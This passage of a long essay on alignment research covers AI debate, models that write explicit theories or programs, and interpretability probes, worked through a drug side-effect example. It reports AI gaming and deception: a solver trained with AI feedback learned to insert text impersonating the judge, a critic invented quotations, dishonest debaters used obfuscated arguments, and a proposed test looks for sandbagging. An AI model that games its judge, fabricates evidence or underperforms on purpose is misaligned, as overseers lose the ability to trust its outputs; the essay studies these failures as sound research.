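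Her argument is weaker for common patterns than for rare ones. A judge could read a random sample of a few hundred posts to tell whether nausea comes up in 20 or 30 percent of the collection. But a complaint that comes up in one post in 10,000 would appear about 41 times in the whole collection, and a judge could not check how common it is without reading most of the posts. Magfrump's network, which combines 15 facts in ways that medicine has missed, would presumably depend on many patterns that a small sample can't show.

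### Obfuscated arguments

In the example of the severity score, the honest debater could find its opponent's mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that honest debaters often fail to do this. In their experiments, people played both the debaters and the judge in arguments over physics problems. The dishonest players used many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to deal with most of them. For example, players dodged awkward questions by using words ambiguously, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was under attack. They had no remedy for long arguments in which both debaters knew there was a fatal error but neither could find it.

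Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. If the judge picks one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each part. The judge will almost always end up with a small range that contains no factor.

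Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater defends an answer with a subclaim that would have about a 50 percent chance of being true even if the answer were false, then defends the subclaim in the same way. If those chances are independent, the debater has almost certainly reached a true subclaim after ten steps, and any judge who examines that subclaim will agree with it.

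Honest arguments are often as long as dishonest ones, and a single error can ruin them just as easily. Barnes and Christiano drew out two honest physics arguments and found that less than half of the tree already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that it is probably sound, and the other says that there must be a mistake in it somewhere.

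A debate about the drug could go the same way. Suppose one debater supports the conclusion "safe for people with weak kidneys" with 1,000 small claims, one of which is false. Its opponent has learned from thousands of cases that the conclusion is wrong, but can't work out from them which claim to attack. A path chosen at random would reach the false claim one time in 1,000, and the judge would have to check 900 claims to have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

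Writing out everything in full is not always possible either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be far too long for an AI to write out in a form people can judge, even when the AI's own calculation is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only be trusted with arguments that are short compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. This was partly why they turned to ideas like learning the prior. People could check a Z of 1,000 rules in full from time to time, but a Z the size of GPT-3 would be too large, and debates about it would face the same problem.

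### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different set of rules. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and the two split that subclaim further. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. If Bob gave that claim a probability *p* and Alice called this too low, she gains 1 − *p* if the claim is true and loses *p* if it is false, before the rules scale her reward for that round. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.

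Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and she has split it into ten subclaims. One is false, but neither player knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to pick one to attack, and nine times out of ten he picks a true one and loses. Under these rules, he instead gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one at random and calls 0.9 too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob can't identify the false subclaim. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob still says 0.9, she gains 0.1 whichever she picks.

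Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win and that Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice with not much more computing power than she has. The first part of the proof assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subquestion that might come up, and that the argument is stable, meaning it doesn't depend too delicately on each part. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

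Their example is a claim that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, ρ is 4, because overturning a quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority. For a conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, since the errors can fall on different subclaims at different times. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the tree. At a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 for the first kind of argument and 1/10,000 for the second. The smaller the reward, the more accurate Bob has to be for anyone to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

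If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail. That seems reasonable for medical evidence, though it could exclude a rule about side effects that needs five conditions to hold at once. Their limit on the size of Bob's calculation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the proof offers little for a tree with ten branches at each level, even if such a tree suits human readers. The first preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

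It's also unclear whether training would lead models to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as Alice and Bob on questions about long stories. Training barely changed Alice's behaviour. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and in a sample debate Bob's probabilities stayed near 0.5. Guan and Hou consider the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They did not get far enough to test whether the rules prevent obfuscation, and they don't regard the result as a refutation.

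### Debate experiments so far

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the judge see the same material as the debaters, on tasks that included maths, coding and logic. The advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Much of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge. If so, the result favours using debate when Z is large, because the judge then also depends on debaters to find the right passage.

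However, consultancy can be too easy for debate to beat. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a better-calibrated judge. The judge again saw the stories only through the debaters' quotations. They also trained the debaters against copies of themselves. Debate was still the only method they tested that made judges significantly more accurate as the debater got stronger.

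Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They tested five pairs of models and measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. For three pairs, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. For the other two, debate made no difference. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

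Debate has also helped human judges, though modestly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while in consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Guessing would score 50 percent, so people were still far from reliable after the debate. A weighted vote of the judges did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall was not statistically significant.

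Of these experiments, the one closest to the question of an explicit model tested whether debate gave judges a more accurate general picture of a topic. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, and the researchers say the benefit transferred to the new statement. But their statistical test gave *p* = 1.0, so the rise is not evidence that the judges had learned anything more general.

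Until then, the researchers had mostly studied judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a model, which gives the model a chance to learn to fool the judge. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved maths problems and another criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

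Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater. About 90 percent of its solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, if training had side effects that nobody understood yet, researchers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and wouldn't know when to stop.

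In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 50 to 150 words. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to make up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues also describe work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier maths problems and found that the critic got better at exploiting the judge even as the solver's accuracy rose.

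None of these experiments recovered an explicit model. The researchers scored answers to maths problems, code, and choices between two statements, but did not require any debater to produce a set of rules that someone could apply to new cases.

### A small trial with a written model

Researchers could run a basic version with today's models, using a drug that doctors understand well and records of 15 facts about each patient and the patient's outcome. D could come from ordinary clinics and D* from clinics that see every patient once a month, so that the number of visits would predict outcomes only in D.

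A language model would propose Z as a tree of up to 1,000 rules. It would see the names of the 15 facts but no patient records, so its first draft would have to come from what it learned in training. Two debaters would see all of Z and one patient's facts, but not the outcome. One would argue that Z implies severe side effects and the other that it implies mild ones, using at most 100 words per turn. The judge, who would have no medical training, would see the patient's facts, the arguments, and the headings and rules the debaters cited. Software would copy those rules from Z to prevent invented quotations. The judge would then estimate the probability of severe side effects.

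As in learning the prior, the debaters' reward would depend on the judge's verdict about what Z implies, never on what happened to the patient. The proposer's reward would be Z's score, calculated using the judges' predictions. A second kind of debate could help assess Z's plausibility: one model would propose a change to Z, and the other would defend the original.

The result on D* would mean little unless it beat several simpler arrangements:

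| Baseline | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Judge with the patient's facts only | The judge gained something from Z or the debate |
| Judge with Z, free to search it for the same length of time | Debate helps people use Z |
| One model citing Z, with no opponent | The opponent is worth having |
| Debate without Z | The written rules add to what the debaters know |
| An ordinary statistical model trained on D | The language model contributed more than the records did |

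Even then, the debaters might be supplying the knowledge themselves while appearing to quote Z. To check this, the researchers could secretly reverse one rule in Z, so that weak kidneys made side effects milder. If the judges' predictions for patients with weak kidneys did not change, they were not coming from Z.

The trial would be feasible but not small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 58 percent in the accuracy of yes-or-no judgements, the researchers would need about 600 judgements in each condition, more than Carro and colleagues collected in all five of their experiments. Elasky and colleagues suggest first running a smaller check of whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge actually checks the critic's claims. Their results also suggest trying a single critique before trying several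 rounds.

### Chess as a test case

Running the test in chess would avoid the need for patient records. Eliciting Latent Chess Knowledge proposes building an AI analyst that explains the moves of top engines and grandmasters as well as the best human analysts do. The internet already has plenty of expert analysis to imitate, so a harder version allows training only on analysis by players below a certain rating. Researchers then lower that rating while top players continue to judge the explanations. This resembles Cotra's sandwiching test, with weaker players as the non-experts. Researchers can also limit how many positions the analyst may explore with an engine for each move, or require that the same training process, without significant changes, produce a world-class analyst of Go or Othello.

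In the trial above, Z would be a handbook of chess principles, and the judge could be a club player who predicts which of two moves a strong engine prefers. The debaters would cite principles from the handbook. The engine can supply as many new positions and answers as the researchers want, including kinds of positions the handbook's author never saw.

An engine can also test many of the explanations. If the analyst says a knight had to retreat because Black was threatening to win a pawn, someone can leave the knight where it is and see whether Black wins the pawn. If so, that confirms the threat, but the engine might have retreated the knight for some other reason. According to the proposal, it is hard to reward the real reason for a move without also rewarding the reason a person would have given.

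## Having the language model write theories and programs that are checked against data

Someone who only wants a rule that works can ask the language model for candidate rules about the drug, test each one against patient records and keep the one that predicts best. If that rule correctly forecasts side effects in next year's patients, it is useful even if the language model made it up when asked and doesn't use it to reach its own answers.

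That is a strong argument for a more modest approach than learning the prior. Researchers don't have to work out what the network has learned, and mistakes in a rule show up as wrong predictions. The approach can also be useful when the language model can only roughly identify what matters. Suppose each of magfrump's 15 facts has a yes-or-no answer, and a rule picks out the patients with a particular combination of answers to three of them. There are 3,640 such rules. If none were related to side effects, a researcher who tested them all at the usual 5 percent significance level would expect about 182 false discoveries. If she tested only ten rules, proposed by a language model that had never seen the records, she would expect an average of 0.5.

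The researcher does need records to compare the rules with, though. Magfrump hoped that GPT-3 had picked up a regularity that nobody had measured, and in that case there would be no such records.

### How WorldLLM works

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind and tests it on a text game. The player is in a room with water, seeds and baby animals, and can walk to an object, pick it up or release it onto another. Water turns a seed into a plant. A baby cow, pig or sheep needs one plant to become an adult, and a baby elephant, giraffe or rhinoceros needs two. The game describes each situation and each result in a short sentence, and the system has to predict the result of an action.

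WorldLLM has three parts. The Scientist writes theories in English, and the Statistician uses a theory to predict what will happen. Both are copies of Phi-3-mini, a small language model. The Experimenter, a much smaller network, plays the game to gather evidence. One round runs as follows:

1. The Experimenter plays and passes on its latest 150 transitions. Each consists of a state *s*, an action *a* and the result *s′*.
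2. The Scientist reads these, along with the current theory and the cases that theory predicted worst, and writes a new theory, *H*.
3. The Statistician reads *H* and scores it by how much probability it then gives to what happened:

$$\text{score}(H) = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log P(s' \mid s, a, H)$$

4. If the new theory scores higher than the old one, it replaces it. If it scores lower by some amount *g*, it still replaces it with probability $e^{-g}$.
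5. After five passes through steps 2 to 4, the Experimenter updates its way of playing and the next round begins.

Step 4 is the Metropolis algorithm, a standard method for searching among hypotheses. It sometimes accepts a slightly worse theory, which helps the search escape from a mediocre one. A theory that lowers the average log probability by 0.02 lowers the total over 150 transitions by 3, so it has a 5 percent chance of acceptance. A full run has 400 rounds and tries 2,000 theories.

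The most successful version of the Experimenter earns a reward of $-\log P(s' \mid s, a, H)$, which is large when the Statistician gave the result a low probability. This encourages it to grow animals, which the theories predict badly at first. A known weakness of this reward is that the agent may keep returning to outcomes that are simply random. Levy and colleagues also tried rewarding changes in the Statistician's predictions. But those predictions change only when the system accepts a new theory, and the acceptance rate fell from about 20 percent to 2 percent. The reward was usually zero, so the Experimenter mostly walked around.

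The table shows the share of test cases in which the correct result was among the Statistician's three most likely valid results, averaged over eight runs. In the "Theory, scripted player" column, the player collected evidence by following a fixed script that started with plants, then went to small animals, then large ones.

| Test cases | No theory | Theory, surprise-seeking player | Theory, scripted player | Fine-tuning instead |
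|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to an object (120) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Holding one object (20) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Holding two objects (7) | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Growing a plant (12) | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Growing a small animal (6) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Growing a large animal (3) | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The theories improved predictions for most kinds of transition, but fine-tuning Phi-3-mini on the surprise-seeking player's transitions gave perfect results. Theories were favored because people can read them and because they should carry over better to new conditions. To test the second claim, Levy and colleagues reworded the game, so that "You are standing on the water" became "The water is beneath you". With the theories, the Statistician no longer predicted any of the growing cases correctly. The fine-tuned model was still correct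 on 7 percent of the plant cases, 21 percent of the small-animal cases and 67 percent of the large-animal cases, though there were only three large-animal cases.

A theory that water makes seeds grow was still true after the rewording and should have survived it. But most of the accepted theories contained lines copied from the game, such as the exact sentence that follows a walk to the water. A more abstract theory grouped seeds with "gentle creatures", including bears and wolves, which the game doesn't have. It predicted that giving water to any of these would produce the grown animal. This is false because animals need plants to grow, but the Experimenter could not test it by pouring water on a baby cow, because the game blocks any release that would change nothing.

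Levy and colleagues attribute the poor theories partly to Phi-3-mini's limited ability, and early trials with a larger model as the Scientist looked better. A stronger model would presumably predict that a cow needs more than water to grow up. A human judging plausibility would use that kind of common sense, but WorldLLM's score doesn't account for it.

### Comparison with the score for Z

WorldLLM's score is the second term of Christiano's, the one for predicting the data. The other parts of the two schemes differ as follows:

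| | Learning the prior | WorldLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | log Prior(Z), based on human judgements | No term; all theories count as equally plausible |
| Who predicts from the text | People, or a model that imitates them | Phi-3-mini |
| Data in the sum | All of D | The latest 150 transitions |
| Who writes the candidates | People, then a model that imitates them | Phi-3-mini |
| Who uses the result | People, on a sample of D* | Phi-3-mini |

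Using only the latest transitions is a practical shortcut, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the system forget what it learned earlier. They suggest storing old transitions, which would bring the sum closer to Christiano's.

The missing plausibility term is more serious. In Barnes's example, the guidebooks about wolf-like dogs and about snow fit the photographs equally well, and only the human prior separates them. In WorldLLM, the choice between two such theories would depend on which one Phi-3-mini happened to write. The Metropolis algorithm also assumes that the search is as likely to propose a move from one theory to another as the move back, but a language model writes some theories much more readily than others. If its proposals didn't depend on the current theory, the search would favour theories in proportion to their fit multiplied by how readily the model writes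 them. This is only roughly true in WorldLLM, but the effect is similar, and the model's tendency to write some theories more readily takes the place of the prior. Christiano wanted human judgement there because he distrusted such tendencies.

Levy and colleagues suggest adding a preference for short theories, which might discourage copying. That preference would be a poor replacement for a human judge, since "husky if the lower half is white" is shorter than any decent description of a husky. A human judge would not be hard to add, because at the acceptance rates they report, a run accepts roughly 40 to 400 theories, which a person could read in a day.

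People don't make the predictions in WorldLLM either. Levy and colleagues say they want theories that improve the language model's predictions "instead of producing correct theories". A text could do that by prompting Phi-3-mini to use something it had already learned, even if a human reader would learn very little from it.

### Theories written as programs

A program gives the same output whoever runs it, so its predictions don't depend on how a reader interprets the text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes an approach in which the language model writes the code and the code then makes the predictions.

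In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose handling uncertainty by having a language model translate ordinary sentences into a probabilistic program. Such a program includes random choices, so it describes how likely different situations are. Background knowledge becomes a set of definitions, an observation becomes a condition, and a question becomes a query. A separate procedure then calculates the answer using the rules of probability.

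Suppose the language model turns a few sentences about the drug into these definitions, with invented figures. Ten percent of patients have weak kidneys. The drug clears slowly in 80 percent of them and in 10 percent of other patients. Severe nausea affects 60 percent of those who clear it slowly and 5 percent of the rest. If a patient has severe nausea, the program gives a 34 percent chance that her kidneys are weak. If a blood test then shows that the drug cleared quickly, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. The program needs no separate rule for reasoning backwards from nausea to kidneys, because the answer follows from the same definitions. If a language model estimated these two chances in separate conversations, its figures could easily contradict each other.

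The 60 percent could be wrong even though the program is consistent. To check it, researchers would still have to run the program on patient records and add up the log probabilities, as WorldLLM does. Wong and colleagues describe their work as prospective. It mainly proposes a way to combine language models with programs, illustrated with small teaching examples such as tug-of-war matches and family trees, and does less to test how accurate the programs are.

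Tang, Key and Ellis built checking into their 2024 system, WorldCoder. According to the survey *Code World Model* (2026), its language model writes a Python program to represent the environment, then refines the program by interacting with that environment. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the finished program takes little compute to run because it no longer calls the language model. For a doctor, this would also mean that a company could not change a rule about the drug by updating its chatbot.

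*PoE-World* (2025) argues that WorldCoder has trouble beyond simple grid games because it searches for a single large program to explain everything. PoE-World instead combines many small programs by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the simplest version, if one program puts the chance of severe nausea at 0.8 because of a patient's kidneys and another puts it at 0.6 because of her age, the products are 0.48 for nausea and 0.08 against, and the combined chance is about 0.86. A program that has no information about the outcome gives 0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. PoE-World built models of complex Atari games this way, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, from a brief demonstration. Small programs should also be easier to check, though a person would still need to consider how they interact.

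Several systems from 2026 focus on how to test the programs. *Mind-Studio* (2026) gives the language model mainly unusual transitions, because most of the others repeat information the model already has, and then chooses the program that best predicts a held-out set. *Tycho* (2026) writes models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, and allows a program to make no prediction for parts of the screen that it can't determine. It reports coverage as well as accuracy. Both matter because a rule about the drug could be right every time it made a prediction but make one for only three patients in a thousand.

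*OPINE-World* (2026), which also works on ARC-AGI-3, treats each wrong prediction as a counterexample that the next program has to explain. This makes sense for a game with fixed rules but would work badly for patients. If a rule correctly says that 70 percent of a group will have severe nausea, the other 30 percent will seem to contradict it. A system that patched its program for each of these patients would accumulate exceptions and predict new patients worse. The probabilistic methods of Wong and colleagues and of PoE-World suit medicine better.

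*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) warns that code can run without errors and still be wrong. In its framework, a person writes the rules in plain language and lists conditions that must hold in every state. The language model then writes a program that has to meet those conditions. For the drug, one condition might be that the amount in the blood never falls below zero. Such checks catch impossible predictions, but a program can pass them all and still get the effect of weak kidneys backwards. Agents in this framework train on the program's output as if it were the truth, so they would learn any mistake the checks missed.

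### Vector Ontologies

In all these systems, the language model receives data or a description of the rules before it writes anything. Rothenfusser and Blando (2025), in *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, came closer to magfrump's idea by asking a language model only for what it had already learned, then comparing its answers with measurements.

Rothenfusser and Blando collected Spotify's scores for about 15 million songs on eight features, such as energy, danceability and tempo. They divided each feature into six ranges, which gives 6⁸ = 1,679,616 possible positions. They asked GPT-4o-mini for the position of each of 50 genres, using 47 phrasings per genre, from the bare name to "I'm feeling" followed by the name. They gave the model the boundaries of the ranges but none of the songs. The result is a small explicit model, a table of 50 genres with eight numbers each.

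The answers were fairly stable across the 47 phrasings, which produced an average of 12.5 different positions per genre. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, a genre's positions were on average 0.156 from their centre, compared with 0.765 for positions picked at random. Only "Let's chill with some" followed by a genre moved the answers in a consistent direction across all genres.

The model's answers were stable across phrasings but less accurate. The centre of its positions for a genre was on average 0.46 from the centre of that genre's songs, compared with 0.66 when Rothenfusser and Blando paired genres at random. The model had clearly learned something about how genres sound. But 0.46 is about three times the spread between phrasings, so asking in more ways and averaging the answers would not remove the error. Some of the error may come from the reference data, because Spotify assigns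 genres to artists rather than to songs. Even so, the experiment suggests that stable answers are not necessarily correct.

Spotify's scores were available through its public interface, so some may have been in the model's training text. If so, the table might reflect recall more than a pattern the model had inferred from descriptions of music. People chose the eight features in advance. A researcher studying the drug could ask for positions on 15 known facts in the same way, but she would not learn that a sixteenth mattered. Rothenfusser and Blando regard answers in words as a very indirect way to find out what the model represents.

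### Programs that test claims about a language model

A program can also express a claim about a language model. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes an assistant that would turn questions about a model into Python programs. One such question is when a model sandbags, or deliberately performs worse than it could. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation. A second model rates the answers from 0 to 10. If answers to the unlabelled versions score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports a gap. The assistant would look for the kinds of task that produce a gap, and anyone who doubts its answer could run the program.

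To train the assistant, Transluce would run about 100,000 programs on 10,000 inputs each and have the assistant predict what they print. If a program prints the gap before the kind of task, the assistant would also learn to suggest tasks that lead to a gap by learning to predict the next line. Transluce points out that this training data can't be wrong, because it comes from running the code.

A program's output can be correct even if the program doesn't test what the user asked. For example, a model might do worse on labelled tasks because the label confuses it, not because it is sandbagging. Transluce's plan, published without results, therefore has people rate whether the programs capture the user's question. Gaps can also appear by chance. If ratings of the same task vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that never sandbags would still show a gap above 1.5 points about 0.9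 percent of the time. An assistant that searched 10,000 kinds of task could find about 90 such gaps, so a person should rerun the program on new tasks before believing the result.

The same approach could test whether a rule about the drug is faithful to a language model. A program could show the model pairs of patients who differ only in their kidneys and measure how much its predictions of severity change. Patient records can't be used for this test because they contain no information about the language model.

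### Statistics of the text or knowledge in the model

Another commenter in the 2021 discussion doubted that success with magfrump's example would count as alignment. Suppose a researcher has GPT-3 write 10,000 imaginary posts about the drug and finds that 30 percent of the writers who mention kidney trouble also complain of nausea, compared with 12 percent of the others. This gives her a rule worth testing, but GPT-3 need not represent that rule anywhere, just as voters need not know the percentages that an opinion poll produces. The commenter agreed that people might get a useful diagnostic model this way, but took alignment to mean getting a system to communicate what it knows when it isn't trying to be helpful.

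Magfrump replied that GPT-3 probably had no general way of separating truth from noise, but would copy one from people when the underlying model was simple. The commenter found this hard to reconcile with the drug example. If GPT-3 only copies what the people who wrote its training text understand, it can't have learned something that medicine has missed. The statistical explanation fits the example better, because thousands of posts can contain a pattern that none of their writers know about.

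The objection seems right about what a successful rule would prove. Checking proposals against data catches bad rules, but it can't reveal better ones that the language model never proposed. Suppose the model could have written a rule that is right for 85 percent of patients, but offers one that is right for 70 percent. Testing will only confirm the 70 percent. Researchers can train an ordinary statistical model on the same records, and if it reaches 85 percent, they will know that something is missing. If it doesn't, they still can't tell whether the language model held anything back.

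None of this makes the 70 percent rule less useful to a doctor. It also helps somewhat with safety, because people who act on a program they have read and tested don't have to trust the language model's honesty for that decision, though they still do wherever they lack a tested program.

### Whether people could still follow the text

A written model might also become unreadable if a system optimises it only for prediction. The text could drift towards odd wordings that a language model can use but people can't understand, or it could carry hidden messages. Rewriting it in ordinary language might make it enormous. A readable model of the whole world could take up terabytes, and it would be slow to use if a language model had to read part of it at every step.

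WorldLLM's theories were still in plain English after 400 rounds. This is only mildly reassuring, because the system chose among just 2,000 drafts, prompted for easily understandable rules each time and never trained the Scientist. Plain English also didn't guarantee that a theory made sense. One accepted theory describes what happens when a player gives water to "an animal's seed", a phrase that makes no sense in the game.

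The best protection is to have people make the predictions, as in learning the prior, because a text they couldn't follow would score badly. An easier check would be to have a different language model paraphrase each theory before the Statistician reads it. If the score dropped sharply, part of the information was in the exact wording. WorldLLM would probably have failed this check, given how much its performance dropped when Levy and colleagues reworded the game.

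Programs avoid the problem of private meanings, since Python carries out the same steps whatever the author had in mind. But a variable called `kidney_function` might hold the number of visits to the doctor, and a reader who trusted the name would misunderstand the program even if it predicted well. As with Z, size is less of a concern when the subject is a single drug, and a language model doesn't need to read the program at every step.

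## Reading the model's knowledge from its internal activations

Looking inside a language model's network might show whether it could have written a better rule about the drug than the one it did, which tests on patient records can't show. If GPT-3 represents how weak kidneys change a drug's effects, that representation must be somewhere in the activations it computes while processing a post, whatever it then writes.

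In 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal, and both preferred studying a model's internals to retraining GPT-3 from outside. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew where GPT-3 stored its medical knowledge or how to make it use that knowledge instead of other patterns it had learned. He had more hope for any method that tried to find the knowledge. Hubinger considered transparency in language models the most valuable direction within standard machine-learning research.

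The best argument for their view is that two different networks can give the same answers. One might repeat textbook advice because judges reward it, while another might give that advice because it matches the network's best estimate. If the judges can check only textbook questions, feedback on answers can't distinguish the two networks, but their activations may differ.

Cotra liked the aim but doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would still work when a network uses concepts people don't have, as Magfrump's drug network would. She also didn't want developers to select models for looking good on the tools, since that could produce models that only look good. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable as long as the tools only had to withstand the training process. He thought people had already lost if a model was actively trying to trick the tools.

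### Passive and active transparency

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky predicted a "massive and important distinction" between passive and active transparency. He expected active transparency to be much shakier and thought it might conceal a fatal problem. He saw far fewer ways for passive transparency to go wrong, but said the technology for it was cruder.

He didn't define active and passive transparency, but other people in the discussion had been suggesting words like "frankness" for a system that openly tells people what it knows. He probably meant that active transparency depends on the system's cooperation, while passive transparency lets people read the system's state without its help. In medicine, a patient's account of her symptoms would be active and a blood test would be passive. One commenter guessed instead that inspecting a trained network would mostly count as active, and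 that only networks built to be readable from the start would count as passive.

### Microscope AI

Microscope AI, an idea associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, might replace the search for Z. Researchers would learn only by examining the network's internals, and nobody would use the network as an adviser. In the drug example, they might train a network on patient records and find that it treats weak kidneys as much more serious in old age. Doctors could then test that rule and use it without consulting the network about any patient, which would avoid the risk of misleading answers.

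Barnes gave some evidence that this can work. OpenAI had built OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images that show what individual neurons in several image networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart just by exploring it. She didn't say how well they could label new photographs afterwards.

Microscope AI and learning the prior both need an object that people can read and that contains what a network would learn from the data. Microscope AI first trains an ordinary network, which is the easy part, and then has to extract a readable object without losing much of what the network learned. Learning the prior searches directly among readable objects, and throughout the search it has to balance how readable an object is against how much of that knowledge it contains.

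An extract also includes the network's mistakes. A perfectly faithful extract from the skin-lesion network would contain the rule that a ruler in the image means the lesion is malignant. People could notice that rule and remove it, but the rules in a faithful extract still have to be tested for truth like rules from any other source.

### Probes and interventions

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-3 represents that the writer of a post has weak kidneys. She collects 10,000 posts, labels each one yes or no, runs GPT-3 on them, and records the activations in one layer at the last word. In GPT-3, these form a list $h$ of 12,288 numbers. A linear probe gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

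$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels. The researcher must then test the probe on new posts, because a linear probe with 12,288 inputs can almost always fit any set of labels on up to 12,289 examples, even random ones. Li and colleagues used probes to look for the Othello board.

A probe can do well on new posts even if GPT-3 lacks the relevant medical knowledge, because a powerful probe can learn it from the researcher's labels. For example, if many of the writers with weak kidneys mention dialysis, the probe could detect that word in the activations and learn that dialysis goes with weak kidneys.

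In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to guard against this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps it fixed across the training and test posts, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are arbitrary, so the network should not represent them, and the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a large probe scores 92 percent on weak kidneys and 88 percent on the control task, the 92 percent is little evidence that the network represents weak kidneys. A linear probe that scores 88 and 55 percent is much better evidence.

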